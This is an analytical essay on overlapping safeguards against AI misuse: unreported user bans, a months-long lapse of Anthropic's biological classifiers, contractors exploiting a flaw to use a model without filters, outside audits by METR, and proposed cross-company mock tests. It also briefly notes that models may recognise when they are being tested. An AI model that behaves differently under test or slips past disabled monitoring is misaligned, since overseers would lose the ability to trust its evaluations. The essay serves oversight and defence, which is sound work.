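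The warning may have been lost between two organizations, because OpenAI could ban users but not investigate them, while the police could investigate but lacked the information. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a different explanation from other plaintiffs, who claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

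If these plaintiffs are right, someone at OpenAI recognized that the police should know, and a team with more authority decided otherwise. That would be a failure of judgement or motive inside one company, rather than a case of nobody taking responsibility. If OpenAI is right, the reason it didn't tell the police remains unclear. Neither side claims that OpenAI kept quiet because it expected the police, the school or anyone else to notice the danger. On the public evidence so far, the case therefore doesn't support the idea that operators rely on each other.

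That evidence is thin. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine article behind much of the September coverage does not describe its sources. According to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026), the journalist who wrote the article was still seeking answers from OpenAI. The lawsuits may eventually reveal internal messages. Messages showing that staff assumed the police already knew about the user would be evidence of reliance, while messages about privacy or bad publicity would point to another cause.

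The case also suggests a limit to making a named person responsible for reporting. The safety lead in the AI teams could change any file, but if the plaintiffs' account is true, naming someone who can only recommend calling the police may not be enough.

Biological misuse raises the same question of who should be told about a banned user. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with its models could have supported weapons development. A DNA supplier would have good reason to check an order from one of these scientists more closely, but it wouldn't know to do so unless someone had told it about them.

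### Layers that fail quietly

When several layers protect against the same harm, one of them can stop working without any visible result. Suppose the developer's safeguards fail completely for a year, while the supplier still stops 80% of attempts. If five people try during that year, the expected number who get through rises from 0.1 to 1, but there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody gets through. A year in which nobody gets through is therefore weak evidence that the developer's layer is working.

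Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on its platforms for outside contractors for eleven months. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers would not have seen any dangerous requests. When Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards, it found no clearly concerning misuse. That was reassuring about the contractors, but the lack of misuse may also help explain why the gap lasted so long. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

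On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned about this from an outside tip, though it then acted within 90 minutes.

These failures came from a wrong setting and a software flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone had relaxed because other safeguards existed. They show that a serious failure can stay hidden even in a company that cares about the risk. A simple precaution would be to count the requests each filter blocks, using a system that the filter's settings can't switch off. If the count suddenly fell to zero on a busy platform, staff would know something was wrong without waiting for an attack.

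### Reasons to expect less reliance

Most of the evidence on social loafing concerns attention, which automated filters don't have. A classifier with a fixed threshold stops the same share of attempts whether or not a DNA supplier exists. This rules out the kind of loafing seen in the Berlin experiments for a large part of the chain, so the human evidence is much less relevant than it first appears.

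People still set the threshold, decide which users are exempt, and choose how many staff review flagged orders. Reliance could affect these decisions instead. Because the decisions are relatively few and often leave written records, an auditor is more likely to find reliance there than in how carefully a nurse reads a label. But each decision also matters more than a nurse's lapse, which affects one syringe. One setting removed Anthropic's filter from 133 million exchanges.

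Operators also know too little about each other's decisions to be swayed by them. A nurse often hears the dose from a colleague before checking it, but a supplier that never learns what an AI model told its customer can't defer to the developer. That is a good reason to expect less priming, but diffusion of responsibility can still occur, as it did in the staged seizure experiment, where students couldn't tell what other witnesses were doing.

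This protection may weaken as operators begin to share information. With a shared list of banned users, a supplier could catch people it would otherwise miss, but its staff might also start to treat anyone who isn't on the list as safe. The list would probably still help, because it would add information that suppliers don't have now. Its designers should make clear that a user who isn't on the list hasn't necessarily been checked or approved.

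Another objection is that courts and customers hold companies individually responsible. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, and a company that expects to answer for its own failures has reason to check as if nobody else will. Such accountability resembles the individual feedback that reduced loafing in the laboratory, and it should work well for harms that are common and easy to trace. After a biological attack, however, investigators might never learn which AI model or supplier had helped. The damage could also far exceed what the company could pay, and liability beyond that amount adds no incentive. Concern for reputation can also discourage action, as it did at OpenAI if the plaintiffs are right.

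The hardest objection to answer is that relying on a better-placed operator can be sensible. Suppose the developer's strictest filter blocks many legitimate biologists. The developer relaxes it, so it stops 80% of attempts instead of 90%, and the supplier improves its screening to stop 95% of the remaining attempts instead of 80%. The share of attempts that pass both checks falls from 2% to 1%, and the biologists get their answers. A rule that every operator must act as if it were alone would forbid this change.

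Such a trade works only if the supplier knows about and accepts its larger share of the job, and somebody checks the result. Otherwise each company may relax because it believes the other is compensating. The supplier's extra work also does nothing to stop attackers who don't need the supplier, such as those with their own DNA synthesizer, and attackers who can choose their route will look for one that avoids the supplier. The average figures therefore understate the risk of reducing the developer's safeguards, even when the supplier does its part.

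### Outside audits as second checks

An auditor who reviews a developer's safety assessment makes a second check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

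This was a primed check, because the reviewers knew Anthropic's answer and had only the company's own account of the evidence. Even so, they probably weren't merely deferring to Anthropic. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or training were good. They also thought the report fell far short of what was needed to confidently rule out misalignment.

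Priming may have a larger effect on which questions an auditor asks. Anthropic's February 2026 report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so a reviewer who had only that report would have had no particular reason to ask whether the filters on those platforms were on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since given its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions in the August report. This check had a more obvious conflict of interest but much better access, and it found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". A human auditor would need access to the full record to make the same kind of comparison.

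Anthropic has since given METR more access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. The two reviews covered different risks, so this disagreement doesn't show what the extra access achieved, but findings like it make a second check worthwhile.

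Reviewers who get more access to a developer's evidence can end up less free to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but everyone else has to take those conclusions largely on trust. If regulators or other operators relax their own checks because METR has reviewed a model, they will be treating an approval as evidence without being able to judge how good that evidence is.

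Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company and too small, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties could make reviewers reluctant to publish unwelcome findings, although METR's published criticism is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it. Revocable authority is a more serious problem, because a company could end an audit just when the auditor has found something important.

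Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially, but an evaluator with no financial stake can still be influenced by reading someone else's review first. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR its draft internal review as well as the report itself. This may have saved time and helped METR find weaknesses. It also made METR more likely to look where Anthropic's own reviewers had already looked.

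An auditor could limit priming by listing the ways the safeguards might fail, choosing which records to examine, and writing down a first estimate of the risk before reading the company's conclusions. The auditor would then read the company's case and explain any differences. Complete separation isn't possible, because the auditor still needs some help from staff to understand the system. Results from the rail-control simulation support keeping the first judgement separate, although nobody has tested this on audits of AI companies.

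Separating the auditor from the company won't help if both use the same inadequate methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled ways to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. Her argument applies less to misuse filters, because an auditor can check whether a classifier is switched on, or measure how many mock harmful requests it misses, without settling how dangerous the model might become.

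An expected audit can also improve the company's own check, which is the opposite of social loafing. Anthropic first looked for its cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found three. While collecting material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

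Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies will also form internal safety teams by the same date, but they have until 31 January to set minimum standards for their safety controls, so the auditors may start before they have a standard to audit against. This could be useful if the auditors help to expose weak standards, but it could also let each company define what counts as a pass.

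Each auditor will presumably examine the company that hired it. Six good audits could still miss a task that none of the companies has accepted, such as telling the others about a banned user. The agreement also doesn't include any DNA suppliers. Finding failures between organizations requires testing more than one of them at a time.

### Mock attempts that cross company boundaries

Seeded tests can measure whether operators catch what they think they catch. Airports use them on baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener whether they spotted the weapon. This gives screeners feedback even though they rarely see real weapons.

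But these tests usually measure a single layer. Inserting an image into an X-ray doesn't test whether someone carrying a mock weapon would get through the whole checkpoint. Likewise, testing an AI developer and a DNA supplier separately wouldn't measure the supplier's conditional miss rate.

To measure that rate, testers would make harmless mock requests to an AI model and then place mock DNA orders based on the requests that got through. If the developer stops 90% of the requests, testers would need to make about 400 to get 40 orders to the supplier. With 40 orders, they could fairly easily distinguish a supplier that stops half of them from one that stops 80%.

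A second test could show whether reliance was the cause. Testers would send the supplier equally difficult mock orders and tell its staff that an AI developer had vetted some of the customers, chosen at random. If staff caught fewer of those orders than of the others, the approval would have made them less careful. About 40 orders in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50%. Detecting a smaller fall, such as from 90% to 80% for a developer, would take about 200 attempts before and 200 after, which would take little effort with an automated filter but a lot of staff time when people review each case.

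The tests have to look real to both the staff and the AI models, some of which can recognize tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. If mock orders are too frequent, staff may also assume that every suspicious order is a test. Combining unannounced tests with prompt individual feedback should reduce both problems, but testers would need to check that it does.

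Companies can't safely run such tests on each other without permission, because an AI developer might ban the tester and a DNA supplier might report the order to the FBI. A small group at each organization would need to know about the test and be able to stop it before anyone received dangerous material or police acted on a false alarm. NIST already plans mock attacks on DNA suppliers and screening programs, so it might be able to coordinate wider tests, although it would need more money and the AI developers' cooperation.

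The most useful tests would continue after the first refusal. Testers could see whether a developer that bans a mock user reports the ban to anyone, whether the report reaches an agency with the power to investigate, and whether that agency connects it with a suspicious DNA order. Testers who stop when the developer blocks the request would count the ban as a success, even if the next operator never heard about the user.
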